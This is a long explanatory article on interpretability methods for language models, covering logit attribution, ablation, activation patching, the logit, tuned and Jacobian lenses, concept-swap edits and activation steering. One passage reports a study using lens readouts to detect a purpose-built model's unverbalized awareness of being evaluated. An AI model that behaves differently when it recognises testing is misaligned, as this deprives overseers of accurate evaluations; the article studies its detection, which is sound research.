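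The number of components needed to reach 90% of the total depends on whether the total is the net sum or the sum of absolute values. Suppose two components contribute 6 and 4, a thousand others contribute 0.1 each, and another thousand contribute −0.1 each. The net sum is 10, and the two large components are enough to reach 90% of it. The absolute values add up to 210, and reaching 90% of that takes the two large components and 1,790 of the small ones.

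In Oskin's main model, the median count was 53 by the net and 23,971 by absolute value. The contributions against the predicted token typically added up to about twenty times the net. He repeated the count on twelve models from other developers, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Across all the models he tested, the absolute counts ranged from about 3,000 to 200,000. The net counts for the twelve outside models ranged from 31 to 330, so "dozens" fits the smaller ones but is a little low for the largest.

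These counts only describe the attributions, so Oskin also tested what happens when he removes components. He set the highest-ranked ones to zero at the position of the prediction, one more at a time, until the model's top token changed. This took a median of 13 components. Removing the same number at random hardly ever changed the token, so the highest-ranked components are necessary as a group, though some may be dispensable individually. Some predictions did not change under any removal. On up to 28% of predictions in the four models he checked, removing more components restored a token that a smaller removal had displaced.

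The removals also lowered the predicted token's logit by less than the attributions implied, only 42–50% of the sum of the removed contributions. Oskin explains this gap by self-repair.

To test sufficiency, he kept a few components at that position, set every other neuron and attention channel there to zero, and let the kept components recompute. He searched for a small set that still produced the same token, adding components that supplied missing inputs and then dropping any that weren't needed. He excluded predictions that the model made even with no components kept. The median set had eight components. Eight random components never produced the token, and the eight with the largest attributions did so only 7% of the time. So the attribution ranking was good at finding components whose removal mattered but bad at finding a set that could produce the token alone, probably because the top-ranked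 components need inputs from others.

The claim that eight components suffice is narrow, because all the earlier positions still run normally and attention can bring in whatever the rest of the model has computed there. The search is also given the answer in advance and checks each candidate set against it. When Oskin started the search from random components, it usually succeeded too, but about a fifth of the time the two resulting sets had no component in common, so it would be a mistake to call any one of these sets *the* circuit for a prediction.

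For the twelve outside models, the median sufficient set had between 2 and 16 components, depending on the model, and both 7-billion-parameter models had a median of 2. However, the search found a set for only 32 of 60 predictions in Qwen2.5 7B, and those may well have been the easier ones.

Setting all other components to zero also removes all the contributions against the token, which makes the test easier to pass. When Oskin kept only the components from the net count, the prediction survived 33% of the time with the others set to zero, 5% with average outputs, and 3% with outputs from other text. In a separate search, he found that small sets could work without zeros. The median set had 18 components when he replaced the missing ones with a fixed linear prediction of each layer's update, and 16 when he used zeros.

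### Whether the net hides opposing work

Dividing by the net can in principle hide components that contribute to the output. In the toy model, 90% of the net is 2.25 and head A alone contributes 3, so the net count lists only head A. It leaves out head B, which cancels half of A's contribution, and the MLP, which also supports "Mary". The absolute count lists all three.

Oskin tested whether components that specifically suppress a losing token were hidden in his net count. For each model, he collected a hundred pairs of positions with the same last four tokens but different confident next-token predictions, X at one position and Y at the other. Where X lost, its negative contributions were neither unusually large nor unusually concentrated, as they should have been if particular components were suppressing it. In the main model, they added up to 0.96 times its positive contributions, compared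 with 0.97 for another plausible token and 1.02 for a random one. Removing the eight components that lowered X the most raised its logit by only 0.3. X usually lost because the components supporting Y contributed more.

This is good evidence that most of the cancellation isn't specific to one competing answer. But it doesn't rule out specific suppressors in some tasks, and GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the correct name's logit in the Mary task. A net count would never include these heads because it reaches 90% before adding any negative contributions.

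Oskin thinks most of the cancelling contributions come from moving information between layers and keeping the residual stream organised. He found that a fixed linear map of the incoming state accounts for about 74% of a layer's update, measured by length. Much of the update is therefore predictable from the incoming state, but it could still help the model make its prediction.

Dividing by the net can also be unreliable, because the net is a small difference between two large sums. In one of Oskin's training runs, four attention channels wrote nearly the same large vector at every position, and the net count fell to one or two components. After he subtracted each component's average output, the count rose to 94. He also cites Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), who traced contributions back through several layers and found that dividing by the net at each step made their ranking no better than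 chance.

The net total still seems the right denominator for working out what supplied a logit, because the shares then add up to the logit the model produced. Oskin's removal experiments also support keeping the sign when ranking components. Removing the 16 components with the largest signed contributions lowered the target's logit by 5.1 times the average change in other logits, compared with 2.9 times for the 16 largest by absolute value. But a net total doesn't show everything that influenced the prediction, so a researcher who wants that should list the large negative contributions separately.

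### Small attributions, large effects

A component with a small attribution can matter a great deal, as the heads that steer the name movers away from "John" showed. In the extreme case, a component writes at an earlier position and has a direct effect of exactly zero, because an attention head has to move its output to the last position before it can reach the logits. The heads that detect the repeated name at the second "John" are an example. *The Hydra Effect* found that entire early layers also have large total effects but almost no direct effect.

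Oskin tried to count the components that act through others. He started from the components in the net count, found the earlier components that supplied 90% of each neuron's input, and repeated this for the neurons among them until he found no new ones. In the main model, this expanded the set from 53 components to 736, or 1.6% of the model. Removing a neuron's eight strongest sources reduced its activation to about a third, while removing eight random ones left it unchanged, so these links were causal. The true number must be larger, because he didn't trace what attention channels had read from earlier positions.

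Attribution also favours late layers. The later half of Oskin's main model received about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half. But removing the 16 highest-ranked components from the later half changed the prediction 32% of the time, compared with 29% for the earlier half.

### Pairing attribution with patching

Researchers usually address this by measuring the total effect as well. Janiak and colleagues recommend combining attribution with activation patching, and testing prompts that have different correct answers so that constant contributions average out. For head A, attribution would give 3 and ablation would give 1.5. Because these differ, the researcher would then recalculate the later components' attributions in the ablated run to see which had changed.

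Patching takes many more runs than attribution. In GPT-2 small, patching each head and MLP separately takes another 156 runs per prompt, and patching each neuron takes 36,864. *The Hydra Effect* used 15 replacement prompts because the results from single replacements were noisy. With 1,209 prompts and 32 layers, each containing an attention block and an MLP, that comes to about 1.2 million runs. Backups require even more runs. Patching head C alone would show no effect, because C only matters when A is missing. Finding such cases requires patching components together, and GPT-2 small has 12,090 possible pairs of heads and MLPs.

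Patching results also depend on choices that attribution avoids. Rushing and Nanda advise against replacing outputs with zeros because this can considerably change the length of the state. They suggest freezing the normalisation scale or patching only selected paths, though freezing the scale removes a response that the real model would have. Results also depend on what is measured. In GPT-2, Oskin compared the fall in the predicted token's logit with the fall in its lead over the runner-up. For a typical number of removed components, the two measures gave opposite directions for the effect in 39% of cases. The lead is the better measure for the same reason that a logit difference is better than a single logit.

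Self-repair may be less of a problem for finding circuits than for measuring exact effects. Rushing and Nanda argue that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so one of these will tend to stand out even if half its effect is repaired. Components near the cut-off are more likely to be wrongly included or left out, and one whose effect is fully repaired could be missed.

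## Reading intermediate states as words: the logit lens and the Jacobian lens

Attribution gives almost no credit to heads that act through later ones, but what those heads wrote is still in the residual stream, so researchers also try to decode the stream itself partway through the model. Nostalgebraist's logit lens does this by treating an intermediate state as if it were the final one. For the state $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$,

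$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

The output is a probability for every token, and researchers usually look at the top few. Since $h_\ell$ is a running sum, the lens applies direct logit attribution to the whole sum so far instead of to one component.

Suppose the toy model's components write in the order embedding, head A, head B, MLP. After each write, the Mary-minus-John difference in the running sum is 0, 3, 1.5 and 2.5. The lens divides each value by the scale of the state at that point, which gives 0, 1.53, 0.80 and 1.25. Adding up the attributions with $\sigma$ frozen at its final value gives 0, 1.5, 0.75 and 1.25, so the two calculations nearly agree. The lens shows a strong preference for "Mary" after head A, and head B roughly halves it.

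Training fits the unembedding to the final state, so applying the logit lens at layer $\ell$ assumes that this layer already represents "Mary" in the output layer's coordinates. This assumption is partly true, because a vector stays in the stream until something cancels it. But a layer can write in a direction that only later layers use. Suppose a later layer of the toy model adds the third coordinate to the first. The state $(0, 0, 1)$ then becomes $(1, 0, 1)$, which favours "Mary" by 2, but the logit lens at the earlier layer gives a difference of 0.

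### The tuned lens and its training target

The first fix for the logit lens was to learn a translation for each layer. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) called the logit lens "brittle". They trained an affine probe (a matrix plus a constant vector) for each layer of a frozen model, to turn that layer's state into a distribution over tokens close to the model's final one. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, this tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens did and was less biased.

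A probe trained to match the final output can benefit from any signal in the state that predicts the output, even one that doesn't cause it. Suppose a token's final score is $y = a + 2b$, where $a$ is a signal in the state and $b$ is a signal that a later attention head will fetch from another position. If $a$ and $b$ each have variance 1 and their correlation across ordinary text is 0.9, a regression of $y$ on $a$ has a slope of $1 + 2 \times 0.9 = 2.8$. But raising $a$ by 1 inside the model would raise $y$ by only 1. The other 1.8 comes from the correlation between $a$ and $b$, which the later head hasn't fetched yet.

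Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, saw this happen in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave it a prompt with the answer "red" and the unspoken middle step "Mars". From 38% of the way through the model, the tuned lens's top word was "red", and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks. The logit lens did show "Mars" and then "red", but until about 58% of the way through it gave meaningless fragments such as "vah".

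They also found that in the first third of the model, nearly all of the difference between the two lenses' readouts came from the tuned lens's constant vector. That vector is the same for every input, so the tuned lens's better predictions in those layers carry almost no information about the prompt. The tuned lens still predicts the model's output, as it was trained to do, but this is a different task from showing what a state holds now.

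### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues replaced the trained map with one that they calculate from the model's own derivatives. Anthropic announced the method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, on 6 July 2026 in *A global workspace in language models*. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here, its entries give the change in each coordinate of the final state for a tiny change in each coordinate of an earlier one. For each layer $\ell$, the lens uses the average

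$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{average}_{\text{prompts},\; p,\; q \ge p}\; \frac{\partial\, x_{\text{final}}^{(q)}}{\partial\, h_\ell^{(p)}}$$

Here $p$ is the position of the earlier state, and $q$ runs over that position and every later one. To calculate the matrix, a researcher runs a prompt, picks one coordinate of the final state, and backpropagates from it to every earlier layer. Repeating this for every coordinate fills it in, so a model the size of GPT-2 small needs 768 backward passes per prompt. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, sampled from text like the model's training data. Their lens beat the other two even with only ten sequences.

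To read a state, the researcher multiplies it by this matrix and then carries on as with the logit lens:

$$\text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\, h_\ell)\big)$$

The logit lens is the Jacobian lens with $J_\ell$ set to the identity matrix. At a single position, the Jacobian of a residual network is the identity plus a second matrix. The identity represents the direct path, which is all that direct logit attribution measures. The second matrix is a first-order estimate of the indirect effect through later layers. The Jacobian from one position to a later one has no identity term, because only attention carries information between positions.

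In the toy example, $J_\ell$ is the identity with one extra entry that sends the third coordinate to the first. Multiplying the Mary-minus-John direction $(2, -1, 0)$ by the transpose of $J_\ell$ gives $(2, -1, 2)$. Its dot product with the state $(0, 0, 1)$ is 2, the correct final difference. If the later layer copied the third coordinate in only half of contexts, the average direction would be $(2, -1, 1)$. If it added the coordinate in half of contexts and subtracted it in the other half, the last entry would be zero, and the lens would miss the coordinate.

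Gurnee and colleagues average across prompts for this reason. They want to measure the model's general disposition to say a word when a state contains a certain vector, rather than how the model uses that vector in one particular prompt. But the lens therefore describes typical contexts, which may not include the one under study.

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* why including later positions also matters. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model looks up "basketball" at the token "Jordan", but "basketball" only becomes a likely next word a few tokens later. Nanda points out that versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position only mildly outperform the logit lens in the Anthropic paper's tests, so most of the measured gain comes from the later positions.

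For those tests, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the output. They measured how often each lens ranked the concept among its top tokens at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step factual questions and on passages that evoke an unnamed concept, but substantial on arithmetic, rhyming, misspelt words and prompts in other languages. The tuned lens came last. However, the tuned lens best matched the model's actual next-token distribution at every depth, while the J-lens matched it less closely than the logit lens did through most of the network.

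*J-Lens*, a post on LessWrong, reports a failed replication on GPT-2, in which the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers. Increasing the number of sequences from 30 to 150 hardly changed the result. Part of the failure is unsurprising, because the J-lens is at its worst when predicting the next word. But it also did worse than the logit lens on a task chosen because, according to the theory behind the J-lens, it should do better there. Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with large production models and say they don't know whether small ones have the same structure, so the GPT-2 result may not carry over to larger models.

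### Swapping one concept for another

The readout compares a state with one vector per token, $v_t = J_\ell^\top u_t$, where $u_t$ is the token's unembedding vector. Each $v_t$ is a direction in the residual stream at layer $\ell$, so a researcher can also use it to edit the state, either by adding a multiple of $v_t$ or by removing the state's component along it.

Gurnee and colleagues mostly used a more careful edit that exchanges two concepts. They put the two lens vectors side by side in a matrix $V = [v_s\; v_t]$, work out how much of each the state contains, $c = V^{\dagger} h$, and set

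$$h' = h + V\big(\text{swap}(c) - c\big)$$

Here $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse, which is needed because lens vectors overlap. Suppose the vector for "France" is $(1, 0, 0)$, the vector for "China" is $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, and the state is $(2.3, 0.4, 4)$. The state's dot product with "China" is 1.7, but most of that comes from its "France" component. The pseudoinverse gives the true amounts, 2 of "France" and 0.5 of "China". Swapping these amounts changes the state to $(1.7, 1.6, 4)$, with the third coordinate unchanged.

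The main test was two-step recall. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "8", and "spider" appeared in the J-lens at the middle layers although the prompt never mentions it. Replacing the J-lens direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" at every position changed the answer to "6". On 50 such prompts, with the replacement chosen at random from the same category, the answer matching the replacement became the model's top output 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions worked less often in all three models.

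The vector for "spider" might contain some of the vector for "8", in which case the edit could change the answer directly rather than through the middle step. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which each edit worked. If swapping the middle step worked only because its vector contained part of the answer's, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The swap of the middle step took effect a median of about 17% earlier in the network, which is good evidence that the model uses "spider" before it has computed "8".

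The edit also worked on the model's plans. The model was about to end a couplet with "the coming fight". When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the edit changed the word before the rhyme as well.

A harder test was whether the same swap would work for many different questions. If "France" is replaced with "China", the model should give China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. Across 16 question types about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Failures were concentrated where the original concept had scored low in the lens before the edit.

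### How much of the state the lens covers

A vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so the lens vectors can usually reproduce any state if enough of them are combined. To make coverage meaningful, Gurnee and colleagues combine only a few lens vectors, typically up to 25, with nonnegative weights. They call the set of states these combinations can produce the J-space. The combinations account for at most 10% of the variance of the activations at any layer, beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. The lens's readouts are also mostly noise in the first third of the model, and in the last few layers they become predictions of the next token.

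The J-space part of a concept's direction affects recall more than its share of the variance suggests. For 90 two-step prompts, the researchers found a direction for the middle concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over other prompts that imply the same concept. The J-space part accounted for roughly 10–15% of that direction's variance. Swapping only this part changed the answer on 61% of trials, while swapping only the remainder changed it on 28%. When they swapped the remainder but held the concept's lens coordinates at their original values, the rate fell from 28% to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect went through the J-space in later layers.

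They then removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position across a band of middle layers, except those for tokens the model was about to output. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on two-step questions dropped to almost zero, but performance barely fell on tasks such as classifying sentiment or extracting an answer from a passage. So the lens misses most of what the model computes, and a blank readout is only weak evidence that the model lacks a piece of information. For example, Sonnet 4.5 must track line length to break text at the right width, but no numbers appear in the lens unless the model is asked for them.

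### Readable but unused

A word can also appear in the lens without affecting the output. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model passages in Spanish, and "Spanish" ranked high in the readout whatever the task. When they swapped it for "French", the model answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

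In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) found the same gap within a single prompt. They studied Gemma-3-4B, an open Google model with 34 layers, on prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In prompts about US cities, the state's name entered the J-lens's top five at the city token from a median of layer 7, compared with layer 22 for the logit lens. The state's name also appeared at the last token from about layer 23. Swapping "Texas" for "California" at the "Dallas" token changed the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", and such edits succeeded in 92% of 40 pairs for US cities and 98% for cities elsewhere. The same edit at the last token produced the new capital in at most 8% of pairs for US cities and 22% for cities elsewhere. On the Dallas prompt, it made the model output "California".

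These success rates aren't directly comparable to the 54–70% for Claude, because they come from strong edits at a well-chosen layer, on the 55 of 97 questions that the model already answered correctly. This doesn't affect the contrast between the two positions. Lens readouts would show "Texas" at both, and only the edits show that the model uses the copy at the city token to produce the capital.

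Zahedi and colleagues also compared how well directions from the two lenses work for interventions. Adding the logit-lens direction at the last token made the model produce a chosen word for at least 90% of items from layers 6–8 onwards, whereas the J-lens direction did not reach that rate until layers 22–30. When they replaced a country at its own token, the model gave the new country's capital for 73% of pairs with the J-lens direction at its best layer, and for 2% with the logit-lens direction at the same layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, describes the logit lens as largely useless for interventions. That is too strong, because these results show that its directions work well for setting an output, though poorly for changing what the model reasons from.

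J-lens swaps failed almost completely on antonyms and on translations from English to French. Replacing the whole state with one from a prompt containing the new word succeeded for 80–88% of those items, so the information was in the state but not along the lens vector. Words with more dictionary senses ranked lower in the lens at their own token. Zahedi and colleagues attribute this to the lens's averaging across contexts, because a word such as "flat", with 24 senses, has less consistent effects from one context to another than a name does.

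### Nanda's review and replication

Anthropic invited Nanda to write his review, and *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* confirms that he is the reviewer. He had an advance draft. With two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, he built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open Chinese model, from just 25 prompts of 128 tokens each.

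The tests on misspelt words and on prompts in other languages replicated. Scores were low on the test with passages that evoke an unnamed concept, but Nanda also counts it as a success because his dataset accepted only one word per passage and related words ranked high. The rhyming and arithmetic tests did not replicate, which he thinks could be due to mistakes in the replication or to a weaker model.

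The most informative case is two-step recall. In Qwen, swapping the middle step did change answers, but swapping the final answer worked better throughout. Claude showed the reverse pattern, which anyone making the smuggling objection has to explain away. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy. If the vector for "Paris" is close to the vector for "France" plus a general "capital city" direction, the model could add the two together without taking a separate first step, and swapping countries would then partly swap capitals too. He still finds the evidence from Claude convincing. The central experiment therefore has no clean replication in Qwen, though the Gemma results fill some of the gap.

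He thinks the lens is good for generating hypotheses but less good for confirming them. He would use it early in an investigation of why a model did something strange, and treat a suggestive word as some evidence, but not conclusive. He expects it to miss important things and produce many false positives, partly because the averaged Jacobian is a crude estimate and partly because people will misread the words. He gives no measured rate and asks for more data on it. He also expects the lens's errors to do more harm in edits than in readouts, because adding a lens vector also adds its error.

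A later test is consistent with his caution. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used lens readouts to predict when a purpose-built model would emit a marker connected with evaluation awareness, the recognition that it is being tested. The paper scored these predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Anthropic's version of the readout reached a median of 0.531 over four benchmarks. A longer list of words raised the median to 0.717, but still scored close to 0.5 on one benchmark. An investigator who doesn't know in advance which words to look for could easily conclude that the readouts contain nothing relevant.

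The J-lens also misses some concepts because it is limited to single tokens. "Blackmail" takes more than one token in Claude's vocabulary, so the lens shows only the fragment "black". Nanda notes that many models split numbers into digits, so there is no lens vector for twenty-two even if the model has a direction for it. Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens that carry more meaning, and his group found tokens for "what does it mean" when Qwen read ambiguous sentences. Subtracting those vectors made the model miss puns and rhymes more often, but ablating them had little effect, and he calls the finding preliminary.

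Gurnee and colleagues tried to get around the restriction with a template lens. For each of about 12,700 words, they had Claude write passages that the word would naturally complete, averaged the model's activations just before the word, and corrected for the overall mean and covariance. The template lens reads "blackmail" correctly, and replacing its "Tchaikovsky" vector with its "Beethoven" vector changes the composer's nationality in the model's answer from Russian to German. But the vectors again come from correlations, and the lens sometimes shows the answer early, as the tuned lens does.

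### The R-lens and the J++ lens

Other researchers have kept the basic design and tried to get a cleaner Jacobian. *R-Lens* starts from the suspicion that errors build up as the gradient passes back through many layers, which would make early readouts the worst. It changes three rules in the backward pass and leaves the model's ordinary run alone:

- The scale in each normalisation of the residual stream counts as a constant, as it does for the final normalisation in direct logit attribution.
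- Each MLP activation function counts as multiplication by a fixed number.
- Where an MLP multiplies two branches together, each branch gets half the credit.

The R-lens shows "Japan" on the token "sushi" at layer 2 in a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, while the J-lens shows it only at layer 14. The R-lens's advantage grew with model size and was absent in the smallest models tested. With these rules, the matrix is no longer an average of true derivatives, so experiments are needed to show that it describes causes. On 30 two-step questions, removing the R-lens direction for the middle concept reduced accuracy much more than removing the J-lens direction did in nearly all the models. This suggests that at least some of the noise in early-layer J-lens readouts comes from the lens rather than from a lack of readable content, a question Gurnee and colleagues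 had left open.

The J++ lens, which Anthropic described in October 2026, deals with a problem in the averaging itself. The J-lens gives every position equal weight, although some contribute very noisy gradients. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) had found in August that most of the Jacobian's size comes from a small share of position pairs, and proposed averaging over only those. The J++ lens instead sorts each layer's activations into clusters, eight per layer according to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), and calculates a separate Jacobian for each. It then combines them with learned weights:

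$$J^{++}_\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{\ell,i}\, J_{\ell,i}$$

In practice, the weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. The J++ lens also uses the R-lens's backward rules and filters out tokens that show up spuriously. In Anthropic's tests, it found intermediate concepts more reliably than either the J-lens or the R-lens. Learning the weights brings back some fitting, but only of eight numbers per layer instead of a whole matrix, so the lens is much less able to learn what merely correlates with the output. The weighted sum is still a single linear map for each layer, so a word with many senses gets only one direction at each layer, whatever the context.

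## Activation steering: how a vector is made and added

Gurnee and colleagues' swap of "spider" for "ant" was an elaborate kind of steering, because the size of the edit depended on how much of each concept the state already contained. The basic operation is a plain addition. At a chosen layer and a chosen set of positions, the researcher replaces the residual state $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

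where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is its strength. The weights stay as they were.

Steering adds the same vector, $\alpha v$, whatever the state already contains. In two similar operations, the change depends on the state. To remove a direction, the researcher subtracts the state's component along it, $h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\hat{v}$, where $\hat{v}$ is $v$ scaled to length 1. To clamp a sparse autoencoder feature with direction $d$ and activation $f$ to a value $c$, the researcher adds the difference between $c$ and $f$ times $d$, $h' = h + (c - f)\,d$.

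| Operation | State that starts at 0.5 | State that starts at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Add 2 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Remove the direction | 0 | 0 |
| Clamp to 2 | 2 | 2 |

Adding the same vector to the model's states on two prompts preserves the difference between them, while removing or clamping the direction erases their difference along it. If the model relies on that difference to tell the prompts apart, removing the direction will show this, but adding a constant may not.

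Activation patching copies in everything from one prompt, whereas a steering vector is usually an average, and researchers want it to work on prompts they didn't use to make it. Prompting changes only the input tokens, and fine-tuning changes the weights, so their effects on the activations vary from input to input. These methods overlap, though. Mazzawi and Wunder (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, build a theory of steering on the finding that a prompt's influence is mathematically equivalent to a temporary change in the weights. *Steering language models with weight arithmetic* applies the contrast behind many steering vectors to fine-tuning. It fine-tunes a model once towards a behaviour and once towards the opposite, subtracts one set of weight changes from the other, and adds the result to the model's weights.

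### From one pair of prompts to an average

"Activation Addition" (Turner et al., 2023), which made the method widely known, describes how to make a vector from only two prompts, without training. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracts the second set of activations from the first. The result isolates the intended concept only if the prompts differ in nothing else, which is rarely true of a single pair. "Love" and "Hate" also differ in how often they occur and in which words tend to follow them, and these differences end up in the vector.

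Rimsky and colleagues, in "Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" (2023), averaged over many pairs instead. In the notation of *Selective Steering* (2026), the vector at a given layer is

$$v = \mu_{\text{pos}} - \mu_{\text{neg}}$$

where $\mu_{\text{pos}}$ is the average activation over prompts that show the concept and $\mu_{\text{neg}}$ the average over prompts that don't. Averaging assumes that the concept contributes roughly the same vector in every pair and that the accidental differences cancel. A difference that runs the same way in every pair won't cancel. If the positive examples are always longer, the vector will partly represent length.

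*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) lists the mean of the pairwise differences and the difference between the two centroids as separate methods, but with matched pairs they give the same vector. When there are no matched pairs, a common substitute is to subtract the average activation over the whole dataset from the average over examples that show the behaviour, as described in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025).

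Subtracting a general average from a steering vector, called mean-centring, can make the vector much more effective. Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, built vectors for simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or naming a country's capital. They averaged the last token's state over prompts that demonstrate the task, such as "hot:cold, old:" for opposites. When they added the raw average for capitals in GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters, the model named the right capital for 32% of countries. With mean-centring, it did so for 64%. A raw average contains a large component common to all text, and adding more of that component pushes the state in a direction unrelated to capitals.

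The number of pairs needed depends on the concept. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses 250 by default. For each of 36 datasets, it compared vectors made from smaller samples with one made from 500 pairs. Similarity rose with sample size, but at quite different rates across datasets. A stable vector isn't necessarily the right one, because a confound that appears consistently in the pairs would stabilize just as quickly.

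### A worked example

In the toy model from the earlier sections, the Mary-minus-John direction is $(2, -1, 0)$. Suppose a researcher wants a vector for "John is the repeated name", which ought to push the model towards "Mary". The researcher writes three pairs of prompts that differ only in which name is repeated, and records the state at the last position of each prompt.

| Pair | John repeats | Mary repeats | Difference |
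|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.5, 0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (1, −0.5, 1) |
| 2 | (2, 1.5, 1) | (0.5, 1, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| 3 | (1, 1, 1) | (0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0.5, 0, 1.5) |
| Mean | (1.5, 0.83, 1) | (0.5, 0.83, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |

The second coordinate falls in one pair and rises in another, so its changes average to zero, and the steering vector is $(1, 0, 1)$.

On a new prompt, the model leans towards "John", with a state of $(0.5, 2, 0)$. As in the Jacobian lens example, one later layer adds the third coordinate to the first. The final normalisation again divides the state by 0.8 times its length.

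| Strength | Steered state | Final state | Mary minus John, unscaled | Mary minus John, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 2, 0) | (0.5, 2, 0) | −1 | −0.61 |
| 1 | (1.5, 2, 1) | (2.5, 2, 1) | 3 | 1.12 |
| 3 | (3.5, 2, 3) | (6.5, 2, 3) | 11 | 1.85 |

Each unit of strength adds 4 to the unscaled difference, half directly from the vector's first coordinate and half through the later layer. After scaling, a strength of 1 raises the logit difference by 1.72 and a strength of 3 raises it by 2.46. Tripling the strength therefore increases the effect by only about 40%, because the normalisation divides a longer state by more. "Mary" goes from about half as probable as "John" to 3 times as probable at strength 1 and 6 times as probable at strength 3.

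Some researchers instead apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences and use the first component, the direction along which they vary most. PCA normally begins by subtracting the mean, which for the same three pairs leaves $(0, -0.5, 0)$, $(0.5, 0.5, -0.5)$ and $(-0.5, 0, 0.5)$, all at right angles to $(1, 0, 1)$. The first component would then describe how the pairs differ and leave out what they share, so anyone who uses PCA for this has to skip the subtraction.

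### Probes, features, trained vectors and lens vectors

Researchers can also use the weights of a linear probe as the steering vector $v$. The usual reference for this approach is Li and colleagues' "Inference-Time Intervention" (2023), which aimed at more truthful answers. However, the direction that best detects a concept may not be the right one to add. Suppose a concept adds 2 to the first coordinate, while unrelated noise adds the same random amount to the first and second coordinates. The difference of means is $(2, 0)$, exactly what the concept contributes. The best linear classifier subtracts the second coordinate from the first to cancel the noise, so its weights point along $(1, -1)$. Adding that vector would also lower the second coordinate, which the concept doesn't affect.

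A sparse autoencoder supplies a list of directions, and the researcher steers by adding one of them. This requires no contrasting prompts, but the autoencoder must have a feature for the concept, and the researcher must have labelled it correctly. The method also assumes that a direction useful for reconstructing activations has the expected effect when added. The researcher can use the feature's usual activations as a scale for choosing the steering strength.

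Gradient training drops most of these assumptions. The researcher freezes the model and adjusts only the coordinates of $v$ until the steered model assigns a high probability to examples of the wanted behaviour. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trains vectors this way, with a penalty for moving the model's output probabilities too far. He argues that trained vectors steer better than differences of means and damage text quality less, citing two earlier papers and his own "Distinguishing Forms from Estimators". His view is compatible with that of *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), which steers a physics model and calls the difference of means a strong baseline.

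A trained vector need not match any concept the model ordinarily uses. Hewitt trained a single direction that produces four unrelated behaviours at four strengths. He doesn't accept that averages or autoencoder features are any more "natural", with some justification, since an average over hundreds of texts isn't a state the model ever computes. But a vector built from ordinary activations does start from something the model produced, which matters to someone who wants to learn what a model represents and not only to control it.

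The title of Hewitt's companion piece distinguishes the form of an intervention from its estimator. The form is what the intervention does to the state, such as adding a constant, and the estimator is the procedure that picks the numbers. Postmus and Abreu varied the form. From the same activations they had averaged, they computed a conceptor, a matrix that shrinks the state along directions in which the task's activations are usually small. In GPT-J, the conceptor reached 82% accuracy on capitals and 52% on antonyms, compared with 64% and 31% for the centred average. They didn't try a vector trained by gradient descent, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from addition itself and how much from using an average to choose the vector.

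Once someone has computed the Jacobian lens, making a steering vector from it requires no examples. A token's lens vector comes from averaged gradients, so steering with it is much like taking one step of gradient training with the objective "say this word". In *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, Makwana (2026) built vectors for Qwen3-1.7B from a few tokens related to the target behaviour. They worked well for simple behaviours, such as answering in capital letters, but were brittle for complex ones that a few words can't capture. This is roughly what one would expect, because the method assumes that words can represent the behaviour.

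### Choosing the layer, the positions and the strength

Researchers mostly choose the layer by trying them all. Postmus and Abreu found that steering worked best at layers 9–16 of 28 in GPT-J and layers 10–30 of 44 in the larger GPT-NeoX. A middle layer is a sensible default because the model may not yet represent the relevant concept in its early layers. If the vector is added near the end, few layers remain to process it, so it can do little more than directly change the probabilities of particular tokens.
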